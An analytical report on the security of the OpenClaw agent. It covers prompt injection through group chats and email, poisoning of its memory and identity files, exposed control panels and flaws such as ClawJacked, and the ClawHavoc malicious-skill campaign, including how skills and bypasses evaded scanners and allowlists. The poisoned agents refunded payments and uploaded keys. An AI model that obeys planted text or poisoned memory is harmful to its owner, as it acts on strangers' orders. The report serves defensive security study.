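| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 30% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 29.6% |

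The totals combine carriers with very different success rates. An attacker's email succeeded in one of 50 cases against Claude Opus 4.6, but every attack through a group chat succeeded against every model. In the group chats, the attacker was a member who mentioned the agent and asked outright for the harmful action. To find the reason, Zhao and colleagues examined OpenClaw's code, which passed group messages to the model under the same "user" label as the owner's messages but labeled text from emails and web pages as tool results. The model therefore had little basis for distinguishing another member's request from the owner's.

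OpenClaw's trust model expects everyone allowed to message the agent to share the operator's authority, so the project could blame this on permissions that were too loose. But the researchers had kept the default group setting, which let any member message the agent, even one who had never paired with it.

Group chat also distorts the comparison between models, because it accounts for 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Opus 4.6. Without the group-chat cases, the attack success rate falls from 10.7% to 1.9% for Opus 4.6 and from 27.2% to 20.1% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The choice of model made no difference in group chats, but attacks succeeded about ten times as often on GPT-5.3-Codex as on Opus 4.6 where the program labelled the attacker's text as outside material or the attack ran through code.

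These percentages come from a fixed set of attacks. The researchers chose ten of the disguises from a catalogue of 77 after pilot runs, and did not report running each case more than once. With 50 emails per model, one more success would move a score by two percentage points. An attacker who adapted the wording to one model might succeed more often, and most mail in a real inbox is not hostile.

### Poisoned memory and identity files

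Researchers call it poisoning when an injection leaves a false note in MEMORY.md or a new rule in AGENTS.md. OpenClaw rereads both files in later sessions, so an injection that does no immediate harm may still cause harm later.

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, published in April 2026, Wang, Tu and colleagues measured the effect of poisoning an OpenClaw agent. The agent ran on a Mac Mini and was connected to a live Gmail account, the payment service Stripe and the computer's own files. The researchers designed 12 harmful outcomes, including emailing a passport scan to an outsider, refunding all recent payments and permanently deleting emails. For each outcome, they first sent the unpoisoned agent a request that could lead to the harm. Then they poisoned its memory, identity files or skills and sent such a request again, usually in a new session. They ran 88 cases on each of four models and averaged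 five runs.

| Model | No poisoning | Poisoned identity files | Poisoned memory | Poisoned skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 33.1% | 44.2% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 63.1% | 80.8% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 75.4% | 83.3% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Average | 24.6% | 64.3% | 74.4% | 68.3% |

In one case, the researchers had the agent record a false memory that its owner habitually issued certain refunds. When they later asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded a batch of payments without asking for confirmation. Without the false memory, it treated the same request as a serious financial step and asked first. In another case, they entered an attacker's web address in the user profile as the owner's backup location. When they asked the agent to back up its settings, it uploaded passwords and access keys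 there. The model could still classify the keys as sensitive, but the profile listed the destination as the owner's.

A large limitation of the study is that the researchers planted the false memories and identities through the owner's own chat channel, and an agent has good reason to obey its owner. The high rates therefore show what happens once the files are poisoned, but give little evidence of how easily an outsider could poison them. Stripe also ran in test mode, so no money moved. The definition of a successful attack was strict in one respect, because any request for confirmation counted as a successful defence, even though a hurried owner might have approved the action.

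Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) raised the same objection in *AutoRedClaw* in October and tested the two halves of the attack separately. In the planting test, the attacker's text could reach the agent only through files, web pages and similar outside material while the agent carried out an ordinary task. They then checked whether the harmful instruction had entered one of the agent's files or a malicious skill had been installed. In the triggering test, the harmful instruction or skill was already in place, and they checked whether it led to harm during a later task.

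On OpenClaw, planting succeeded in 65.7% of cases and triggering in 69.2%, averaged over DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An outsider can therefore do what Wang and colleagues had done through the owner's channel. The persona file, SOUL.md, was the easiest to poison, and the operating instructions in AGENTS.md were among the most harmful once poisoned. A complete attack must succeed at both stages. If the two stages were independent, the rates for GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would imply that a little over a third of attacks work from start to finish.

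That estimate is probably far too high for attacks in general because of how the researchers chose their cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the attacks and the simulated applications around them, and the researchers kept an attack only if it had worked on OpenClaw running the same model. Only about a fifth of the planting attacks and somewhat under half of the triggering attacks qualified. Because the benchmark contains only attacks already known to work on OpenClaw, it is mainly useful for comparing models and programs. Even with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chosen planting attacks succeeded only 81.3% of the time when the researchers ran the benchmark, which suggests that chance affects each run.

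Li and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 on two older collections of injection attacks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Both models failed at most 1% of the time on these, but more than 60% of the time on the new planting attacks. A low failure rate on older tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist attacks designed for a new kind of agent.

### Results on newer models

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models than any of theirs in the three studies. Anthropic had moved from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, which it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra. AutoRedClaw appeared a month after GPT-6 Astra but tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.4. The three studies therefore better describe the models people used with OpenClaw around the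 time of the March warnings than those available at the end of the year.

The newer models resist injection better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of what it was. OpenAI generated these attacks with the same automated system it used to train the model's resistance, so the model had already been trained on similar attacks.

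A test by the security company Gray Swan gave a less favorable result. It used 1,810 attacks selected from the company's public competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a large improvement within one generation of models.

Progress at Anthropic has been less even. In June its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but Anthropic reported that it fell between two earlier Anthropic models on safety tests for coding and computer use. In September Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. Users of other models may have less published evidence to consult. When VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents, it listed no published injection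 benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models.

None of these tests used OpenClaw. A model that resists planted text in a company's own test environment may do worse in a program that presents a stranger's group message as if it came from the owner, or that reloads a poisoned file on every turn.

### How much belongs to the architecture

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, not specific to any one model. Their main evidence is that poisoning raised the attack success rate for all four models, and more than tripled it even for Opus 4.6, the most resistant. This shows that the tested models share the weakness, but the choice of model still matters. With the same poisoned identity files in the same program, Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 33.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 85.4%.

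Attacks that bypass the model's judgement are better evidence of a structural problem. When Wang and colleagues put harmful instructions in the written part of a skill, Opus 4.6 followed them in 3.3% of cases. When they hid the harmful action in a script that came with the skill, it succeeded every time. OpenClaw ran the script without the model reading the code, so training the model to resist planted text would not have helped. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better because it occasionally opened the script first and refused to run it.

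The same model can also be much safer in a different program. Li and colleagues ran their planting attacks with Sonnet 4.5 in several agents similar to OpenClaw. The attacks succeeded in 62.0% of cases in OpenClaw, 18.7% in ZeroClaw and 6.0% in SeClaw. ZeroClaw completed almost as many of the users' legitimate tasks as OpenClaw (75.3% against 76.0%), while SeClaw completed only half. The comparison favours OpenClaw's rivals, since the researchers had selected attacks that worked on OpenClaw, and SeClaw comes from the same laboratory as the benchmark. ZeroClaw also lost more usefulness with GPT-5.4 and in the triggering test. But selection alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 40 points with the same model.

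"Architecture" can therefore refer to the language model, which takes in orders and information as one sequence, or to the program around it. Training has made planted orders less effective, but they can still work. OpenClaw's developers can change the program, including how it labels a group message, which files it reloads and whether a script can run without being read first. These decisions led to some of the worst results in these studies, including the 100% result in group chats. Wang and colleagues' claim holds if it means that choosing a better model is not enough, but OpenClaw could still have been much safer with the models of March 2026.

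Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. Willison points out that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something works. David C advises against using a language model in systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Accepting an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts would be reckless for an agent that can empty a wallet overnight, though it might be tolerable for one that only drafts replies for its owner to check.

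## Control panels left open and flaws in the program

OpenClaw's control panel is a web page where the owner chats with the agent and changes its settings. An attacker who gets past its login has the owner's authority and does not need to trick the model. In early 2026, many owners put this page on the internet. Flaws in OpenClaw also let outsiders take over gateways that were not on the internet.

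### How a local panel ends up on the internet

By default, the gateway accepts connections only from its own computer, on port 18789 (a numbered channel for network traffic). OpenClaw's documentation recommends using an encrypted tunnel to connect to a gateway on a distant machine, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild* by Censys, a company that scans the internet. Censys found thousands of owners who were not using one.

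In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz, who works for the security ratings company Bitsight, retraced the steps that leave a control panel open. Someone who wants to reach the agent from anywhere rents a cheap cloud server and installs OpenClaw on it. During setup, they choose where the gateway should listen. The "LAN" option opens it on every network the machine belongs to, not only a local one as the name suggests, and for a cloud server that usually includes the internet.

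When the owner opens the panel from home, OpenClaw blocks the connection because it is unencrypted. The error message names the setting that disables this check, and Cruz found that turning off the check was one of the two most common workarounds. The panel still requires a password or a token, a secret string that does the same job. But OpenClaw set no minimum length, and Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a".

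The other common workaround was a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to the gateway. Because the proxy runs on the same machine, a stranger's request appears to come from the owner's computer. Fogel and Cohen (2026) report in *Caught in the Wild* that until late January the gateway had its login off by default and treated every connection through a proxy as local. The first release under the name OpenClaw removed the option to run without a password or token. Moltbot installations could still run without either, and Cruz saw the number of exposed ones keep growing even after the project had dropped that name, though he could not explain why.

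*ASTELD* also mentions misconfigured Docker containers. A container is a packaged environment with its own network, so the owner has to open a port to reach a gateway inside it. A wrong setting opens that port to everyone.

Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy gateway and received the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection. The more sophisticated ones bypassed the model and sent commands straight to the gateway, using functions from OpenClaw's source code. Some asked the decoy to fall back to an older version of its connection protocol that predated a security fix.

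### What a stranger could read and do

Jamieson O'Reilly, the penetration tester quoted by Krebs on Security, found open panels by searching for them in late January. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated the discovery. The gateway's configuration file contained the credentials for every connected service. An outsider could also type into the panel's chat box and have the agent run its skills. In the case MITRE describes, this led to root access (full control) inside the agent's container.

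An intruder could also download the conversation history from every connected chat app. In a post on X quoted by Krebs on Security, O'Reilly wrote that this meant "months of private messages and file attachments". The intruder could add messages to ongoing conversations, or send data out through the agent's existing connections, where it would look like normal traffic. An owner who relied on the agent to relay messages would see only what the intruder let through. If a colleague asked whether a payment request was real, the intruder could remove the question or change the agent's answer.

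On 22 February a seller on the criminal forum BreachForums offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000, according to VentureBeat. The main attraction was the executive's OpenClaw assistant, whose unencrypted files held their conversations, including details about family and finances. The buyer would also get the company's production database and keys to a trading account. VentureBeat does not report how the seller got in, so the case is better evidence of how much an agent collects than of the danger of an open control panel.

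### How many panels were exposed

An exposed instance is an installation whose control interface can be reached from the public internet. It may still require a password, and it may have no known flaw. Published counts vary widely. O'Reilly's count in January was in the hundreds. On one day in February, the security-rating company SecurityScorecard produced figures of more than 40,000, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, and more than 135,000, reported in Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026). On 24 March, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a search during an interview with VentureBeat and found almost half a million. A week later, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) put the number at 63,070.

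| Date in 2026 | Who searched | Count | What the search counted | Evidence about access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | O'Reilly | Hundreds | Control panels | A few fully open |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Web pages with the panel's title | Most asked for a token |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Different instances seen over 13 days on port 18789 | None |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, then over 135,000 | Instances, on a constantly updated dashboard | 63% of the lower figure rated vulnerable |
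| 24 March | Maor | Almost 500,000 | Unknown; he published no query | None |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Instances labelled OpenClaw on four ports | None |

Sources differ even on O'Reilly's figure. The security blog HackingPassion reports that he found more than 1,800 panels within seconds using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Eight had no login, 47 had a working one, and the rest "fell somewhere in between". It is unclear from this account how many of the 1,800 he examined, so eight is not a reliable estimate of how many were fully open.

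The Censys count of 21,639 is easier to check because the company published its query. Censys searched for page titles containing either of the program's two earlier names, so it probably missed panels that already carried the name OpenClaw. Bitsight's figure of 30,000 includes everything the company saw over 13 days, including servers that people set up for an afternoon and then deleted, so fewer were online at any one time.

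SecurityScorecard's count rose from 40,214 instances to 135,000 in a day, more likely because the scan had reached more of the internet than because some 95,000 owners had put their panels online. The first 40,214 instances sat on 28,663 internet addresses, so a count of addresses would have been 29% lower.

The figure of 500,000 is the least reliable. Maor said his search had returned 230,000 a week earlier, which would mean that exposure doubled in seven days. But he searched the Censys database, where CyberDesserts found only 63,070 instances a week later. A broader query might have included old records or counted some machines more than once, but nobody can confirm this without seeing the query. *ASTELD* nevertheless repeats the half-million as the approximate number of internet-facing instances.

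CyberDesserts published its query and counted only machines that had answered a recent scan, so its figure is a reasonable minimum for the end of March. The search probably missed panels behind a reverse proxy, which usually use an ordinary web port rather than one of the four it covered.

CyberDesserts compared its count with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concluded that exposure had fallen by 53% in six weeks, probably because the warnings had worked. That comparison is valid only if the two companies' scanners count in the same way. The two published searches of Censys data show a rise, from 21,639 at the end of January to 63,070 at the end of March, although they used different queries. Exposure may have peaked in between, but the evidence for a fall is weak. CyberDesserts also points out that when an owner closes the port, the agent disappears from the count but keeps all its permissions.

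Few of the scanners tested whether an attacker could get in. The security researcher Maor Dayan, whose work Conscia summarises, found 42,665 exposed instances and actively verified 5,194 of them, about 12%, as vulnerable. SecurityScorecard's figure of 63% is much higher, but a scanner can rate an installation as vulnerable from its version number without trying an attack. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breaches, though this does not establish that attackers got in through OpenClaw.

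The evidence therefore suggests that tens of thousands of panels were reachable in February and March, and that an attacker could probably have taken over several thousand of them. It is not known how many held anything valuable. Among the panels Bitsight could trace, the most prominent sector was technology, which includes hosting companies that rent servers for a few dollars to people who want to experiment. Bitsight also traced some panels to healthcare, finance and government.

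On 31 March GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, recorded 9,993 addresses probing port 18789, which OpenClaw uses, and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software can use the same port, so some of the probes may have been aimed at something else.

### A link that gave away the access token

These counts don't include laptops whose gateways accept only local connections. Those laptops were still at risk from CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that let an attacker take over the agent after its owner clicked one link.

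The control panel's web address could include a setting called gatewayUrl, which specified the gateway the panel should connect to. According to *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the panel connected to that gateway without asking and sent it the owner's token. An attacker could therefore get the token if the owner clicked a link that opened the panel with the attacker's server set as the gateway.

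With the token, the attacker could log in to the real gateway. If the gateway was closed to the internet, the attack could go through the owner's browser, which ran on the same computer and could reach it. The attacker could then change the sandbox and tool settings and run commands, according to GitLab's advisory. MITRE found that an attacker could turn off confirmation prompts, escape the sandbox and control the whole computer within milliseconds of the click.

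OpenClaw's developers had assumed that a gateway address in a link came from the owner. The design also relied on outsiders being unable to reach a local-only gateway, but a website could reach it through the owner's browser.

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) announced the discovery on 1 February. The company's code-auditing system had found one flaw, and its researcher Mav Levin combined it with another that he had found himself. OpenClaw had released the fix shortly before, in version 2026.1.29. The flaw received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

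There is little evidence that criminals used the flaw. On 3 February the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a working demonstration but no attacks, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official record of the flaw. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) presents it as an example of "actual security breaches", but explains how someone could exploit it and names no victim. CISA's entry dates from two days after the flaw was published, so it cannot rule out later attacks on people who had not updated.

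### ClawJacked

Four weeks later, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) described another way for a website to take over a local gateway, an attack Oasis named ClawJacked. The owner only had to visit the attacker's website, without clicking a special link to the panel or installing a skill. The attack worked even if the gateway accepted only local connections and had a password. The researchers stressed that they had attacked "just the bare OpenClaw gateway, running exactly as documented" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

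Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but Techzine's *Flaw in OpenClaw allows complete takeover of AI agent* explains that they do not apply this restriction to WebSockets, the lasting two-way connections that the gateway uses. Code on the attacker's page could therefore connect to the gateway from inside the owner's browser and start guessing the password. OpenClaw limited the number of login attempts from other computers, but *ASTELD* reports that it exempted connections from the same computer. The code could keep guessing until it got in, and it would soon guess a short or common password.

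The developers had assumed that local traffic came from the owner. That assumption had already failed in January, when reverse proxies made strangers' requests look local. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours of the report, according to TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'*, which urged users to move to version 2026.2.25 or later. The Hacker News described the takeover as something the flaw could have allowed, not as an actual attack.

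ClawJacked and CVE-2026-25253 are separate flaws, though *ASTELD* and *Uncovering Security Threats* both treat them as one. The January update stopped the panel from leaking the token, but users who installed it and not the February update remained open to password guessing.

*ASTELD* describes a later flaw, rated 9.9, in which the gateway did not check a connecting program's claim to be an administrator. In May, the security company Cyera disclosed four more flaws under the name Claw Chain, the worst rated 9.6.

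### Familiar errors in an unfamiliar program

CVE-2026-25253 and ClawJacked could both have occurred in a program with no language model. Any web panel might send a password to the wrong server, and any local service might fail to limit password guesses. O'Reilly took a similar view of his own findings in 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, saying that every vulnerability he had found had troubled ordinary software for decades and that exposed admin pages were "as old as the web itself". He also praised Steinberger for starting on fixes immediately.

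*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorted 470 security advisories by the part of the program they affected. The gateway's connections accounted for 25.7%, the chat-app adapters for 25.3%, and the rules on which commands may run for 16.4%. Only 2.3% concerned the model's context, where planted instructions take effect.

An owner could limit the agent to certain people, but several adapters recognised those people by names that users can change. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, for example, an owner might approve "alice", meaning the account with that permanent ID, but anyone else could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders. On Telegram, someone who gave up a username could unknowingly pass their access to whoever claimed it next. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 13 advisories for this type of flaw.

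For Telegram, one of the project's automated tests had confirmed that approval by username worked. When the developers fixed the flaw, they kept the test but reversed the expected result, so it now checks that approval by username fails. Most of the fix was deleting code. Suwansathit and colleagues blame the repetition on the lack of a shared identity check, which meant each adapter's developer had to decide separately which name to trust.

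OpenClaw checked commands by comparing their text with a list of permitted programs. This check was weak because the same command can be written in many ways, and some permitted programs can start others. An attacker could get past it by splitting a command across lines or shortening one of its options. *ASTELD* describes a related problem with approvals. If the owner chose "allow always" for a command that launches another program, OpenClaw saved the approval only for the outer command. An attacker could later use that command to launch something harmful without a new prompt.

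Eykholt and colleagues found the same weakness in the commercial bug-fixing assistant they tested in 2025, so it can't be put down simply to OpenClaw's origins as a weekend project. The assistant's developers had blocked an option that lets the search program "find" run other programs, but had left a nearly identical option available. The company missed this despite its stricter coding standards and formal reviews. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that many agent vulnerabilities are old ones that have recurred.

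A smaller group of flaws depends on the model. In one, OpenClaw copied a Slack channel's metadata into the model's instructions, so text in the metadata could act as a command. Suwansathit and colleagues found similar routes through error logs and file paths. A folder's name, which is harmless text in ordinary software, could influence what the agent did next. The 2.3% share understates this group, because the project does not normally count prompt injection by itself as a flaw.

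Some flaws are old coding errors that can be reached in a new way. One of OpenClaw's tools let the model specify a gateway address, and the program then connected to that address and sent its token. The error resembles CVE-2026-25253, but the address came from the model instead of a link, so planted text could trigger the connection without a click from the owner. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that three flaws of moderate or high severity could be combined so that a model's tool request led to control of the computer, with no login required. A developer who assessed each of the three separately could underestimate the danger.

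MITRE puts more weight on what is new. Its investigation describes "entirely new exploit execution paths" and lists seven techniques it considers unique to OpenClaw. It argues that the most dangerous attacks may abuse the agent's normal features, such as its ability to change its own settings. But MITRE also reports that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere, which makes "entirely new" hard to defend. There is better evidence that the consequences are new. A stolen token for an ordinary web panel exposes whatever that panel manages, whereas OpenClaw's token gave access to the owner's messages, accounts and files, and to an assistant that could search them on request.

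Eykholt and colleagues distinguish flaws by whether an update can fix them. They class CVE-2026-25253 as a temporary programming bug, and a problem they discovered themselves, in which leftover containers could overwhelm the system, as a design oversight. But OpenClaw usually runs with all of its user's privileges and can edit its own code and settings, so in theory a planted instruction could make it switch off its protections. On computers that allow administrator commands without a password, a hijacked agent could also change the users' passwords and keep control of the machine. The same permission lets the agent install system updates for the owner.

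## Malicious skills and poisoned software packages

Attackers can also reach OpenClaw users through software the users choose to install, a method known as a supply chain attack. In early 2026, criminals uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub. Someone also tampered with an update to the coding assistant Cline so that it installed OpenClaw on users' machines.

### A manual that can run programs

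A skill's instructions can be read as a manual, but the skill is also a program, because the agent acts on those instructions and can run any accompanying scripts with its operator's permissions. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) points out that instructions in ordinary language can trigger operations on the computer.

Attackers have used both the scripts and the instructions in skills. Koi (2026), a security company, found a skill on ClawHub named "rankaj" that was disguised as a weather tool. Its script read the agent's settings file, which can hold keys to paid AI services, and sent the contents to an outside address. Many other malicious skills contained no harmful script, but their instructions told the user to first install a helper program that was malware.

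A scanner that examines only code misses malicious instructions in a skill. A model will also miss malicious code if it reads only the instructions, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the April experiments on poisoned skills.

### From upload to use

In early February, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub without prior review, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. Users had to judge a skill by its name, description and download count, all of which an attacker could manipulate.

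O'Reilly demonstrated this in January with an experiment that Krebs on Security cited. He published a harmless skill that contacted his server when someone ran it, and used fake downloads to push its count past 4,000, making it the most downloaded skill on the site. By his account, developers in seven countries then ran it. A criminal could have used the same skill to steal their credentials.

Koi counted 29 malicious skills with names like "clawhubb", chosen to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's command-line tool.

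In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that 77.9% of the 65,175 skills listed on 22 June had neither a star nor a comment, so other users' opinions gave little warning. Of the skills they could read, 85.1% contained signs of privileged access, such as shell commands or network connections. They detected these signs by matching patterns in the text, which can show what a skill may ask an agent to do but not whether it is dangerous.

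A skill's behaviour can change after installation, and a check at upload cannot cover instructions that the publisher writes later. A Snyk study, *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on outside material, such as instructions or code fetched during use. The skill for Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, told agents to check for a new version and overwrite their local copy. Whoever controlled Moltbook's website could therefore have sent new instructions to every agent that used the skill.

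Steinberger responded to the first attacks by letting users report skills. ClawHub would automatically hide any skill reported by at least three users. Antiy considered this necessary but far from sufficient, and recommended automated analysis and a dedicated response team. A malicious skill could stay up until three people recognised it, and its publisher could upload it again under another name. ClawHub removed a fake version of its command-line tool on 3 February, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* found a variant still available with nearly 100 installations.

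### ClawHavoc and the February counts

Koi researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from an OpenClaw agent. They found 341 malicious skills, or 12% of the total, and Yomtov validated each one. These skills installed malware, opened a backdoor or stole credentials. Koi attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

A ClawHavoc skill came with professional-looking documentation and a section headed "Prerequisites". Windows users had to download a password-protected archive and run the program inside. The password, which the documentation supplied, kept automated antivirus scanners from looking inside. Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal. The command displayed an official-looking address while it fetched a program from the attackers' server.

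On Macs, that program was Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The skills offered what OpenClaw's early users were likely to want, including 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube tools and 17 that claimed to connect to Google's office programs. Antiy argues that technical knowledge gave users little protection, because people who often set up AI tools are used to installing extra components.

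Antiy traced the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account. Koi disclosed the campaign the next day. Several counts of malicious skills followed within about two weeks, but they measured different things.

| Source and date | Malicious | Out of | What the count included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, about 1 February | 341 | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Skills that Yomtov validated as attacks |
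| Antiy, 5 February | 1,184 | ClawHub's full history | Packages Antiy classed as malicious, including deleted ones |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 5 February | 76 | 3,984 skills, mainly from ClawHub | Flagged skills that the researchers had confirmed by hand |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | All of Koi's findings so far |

Antiy's count of 1,184 malicious packages includes some that ClawHub had already removed, so it doesn't show that the problem tripled in four days. Dividing it by the 3,498 skills that remained on the site when Antiy published would not give a meaningful rate for the same reason. Two accounts had uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages. Koi's count later more than doubled while ClawHub almost quadrupled in size, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to at most about 8%.

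The figure of 76 in Snyk's ToxicSkills study is low because the researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged. They counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted copies under new names or accounts separately. Their scanner found suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, close to the 12% that Koi classed as malicious. The unfinished checking therefore probably explains much of the gap between Snyk's 76 and Koi's 341. Eight of the 76 were still available when Snyk published.

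Snyk (2026) announced its findings under the headline "Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads", which was much more alarming than its technical report. In the report, 1,467 is the number of skills with at least one security issue, which could be as minor as fetching outside web pages. The scanner detected prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills, and 534 skills, or 13.4%, had at least one issue that Snyk rated critical. The researchers had confirmed 76 malicious payloads.

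The ClawHavoc campaign was large, but nobody has established how many people lost passwords or money to it. Koi, Snyk and Antiy counted packages rather than victims. Antiy found 60 malicious packages from one account still online, with a total of 14,285 downloads. Some of those downloads may have been fake or made by researchers, and people who downloaded a ClawHavoc skill were infected only if they then followed its installation instructions.

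### Stealers that passed the new checks

In response to the February findings, ClawHub began scanning its skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines about 70 antivirus engines, and introduced an automated review called ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the site from February to May and found five malicious skills that these checks had not blocked. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the findings on 25 June.

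Two of the five skills delivered a credential stealer for Macs. One account had published both on 17 May, as assistants for the trading site TradingView. They used the ClawHavoc method almost unchanged, with a false prerequisite, a page of instructions on another website and a disguised terminal command. The server and the stealer were different. ClawHub's audit passed one skill and had returned no verdict on the other by the middle of the month. A scanner designed to recognise the false prerequisite could have caught both, since more than 300 skills had used it in February.

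A third skill delivered the original Atomic stealer. Its publisher put the harmful command at the start of a text file and added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security company, JFrog, disclosed the skill in March, but in mid-May VirusTotal still rated it clean and users could still download it.

The other two did not contain malware in the usual sense. One gave financial advice and told the agent always to use links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products by editing a file on a website. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to launch a new token, after the organiser had bought some at the lowest price. An antivirus engine has little to detect in either, because the agent performs ordinary actions for a dishonest purpose.

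OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so its findings show that known methods still worked in May, but not how often. Palo Alto Networks also sells products, including Koi's, that protect against such skills.

### Three scanners and little agreement

On 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen its skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the scanning, and was written by the people responsible for it at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA. The paper compares three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 skills from 31 May. ClawScan uses a language model to rate each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious, based on the scanners' results, information about the publisher and the skill's history. ClawScan rated 206 skills (0.3%) malicious and 37.8% suspicious.

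| Scanner | What it looks for | Skills flagged | Share of the 206 malicious skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware and websites with a bad reputation | 5,225 | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text | 4,434 | 12.6% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Excessive permissions and undisclosed behaviour | 32,856 | 6.8% |

The three scanners together flagged 35,600 skills, and 81.9% of these had a flag from only one scanner. All three flagged the same 468 skills, which is 1.3% of the flagged skills and 0.69% of the whole collection. Zheng and colleagues present the 0.69% as a share of the flagged skills, which makes agreement look rarer than it was.

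Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners flag skills at different rates. SkillSpector flagged almost half the collection, including 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. Static analysis flagged only 4,434 skills, so all three scanners could have agreed on at most 12.5% of the flagged skills. The scanners also look for different things. For example, a skill that sends meeting notes to another program may deserve a warning about permissions even if it contains no malware.

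A flag from a single scanner can therefore be a false alarm or a danger that the other two cannot detect. If ClawHub blocked only skills that all three flagged, it would let through at least 192 of the 206 rated malicious, because SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them. If it blocked every skill with any flag, it would remove more than half the collection, including 15,273 skills that ClawScan rated clean. It would still miss 50 of the 206 because no scanner flagged them.

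These calculations use ClawScan's verdicts as the standard, but Koc and colleagues warn that the verdicts are not established facts. ClawScan received the scanners' results before issuing its verdicts, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. Its "malicious" category also differs from Koi's. It includes a browser tool that promotes ways to get around websites' bot checks and may harm other people rather than whoever installs it. The share of skills labeled malicious fell from 12% in early February to 0.3% in May, which is encouraging, but the fall reflects a change in definition as well as removals and rapid growth.

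### How many flags survive a closer look

Xiong and Zhang asked two people with experience in software security to judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers flagged a skill if they found a definite concern that deserved human attention, which is a lower standard than malice. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final label for each skill.

| Scanner | Share of its flags that reviewers supported | Share of concerning skills it flagged |
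|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 67% | 61% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |

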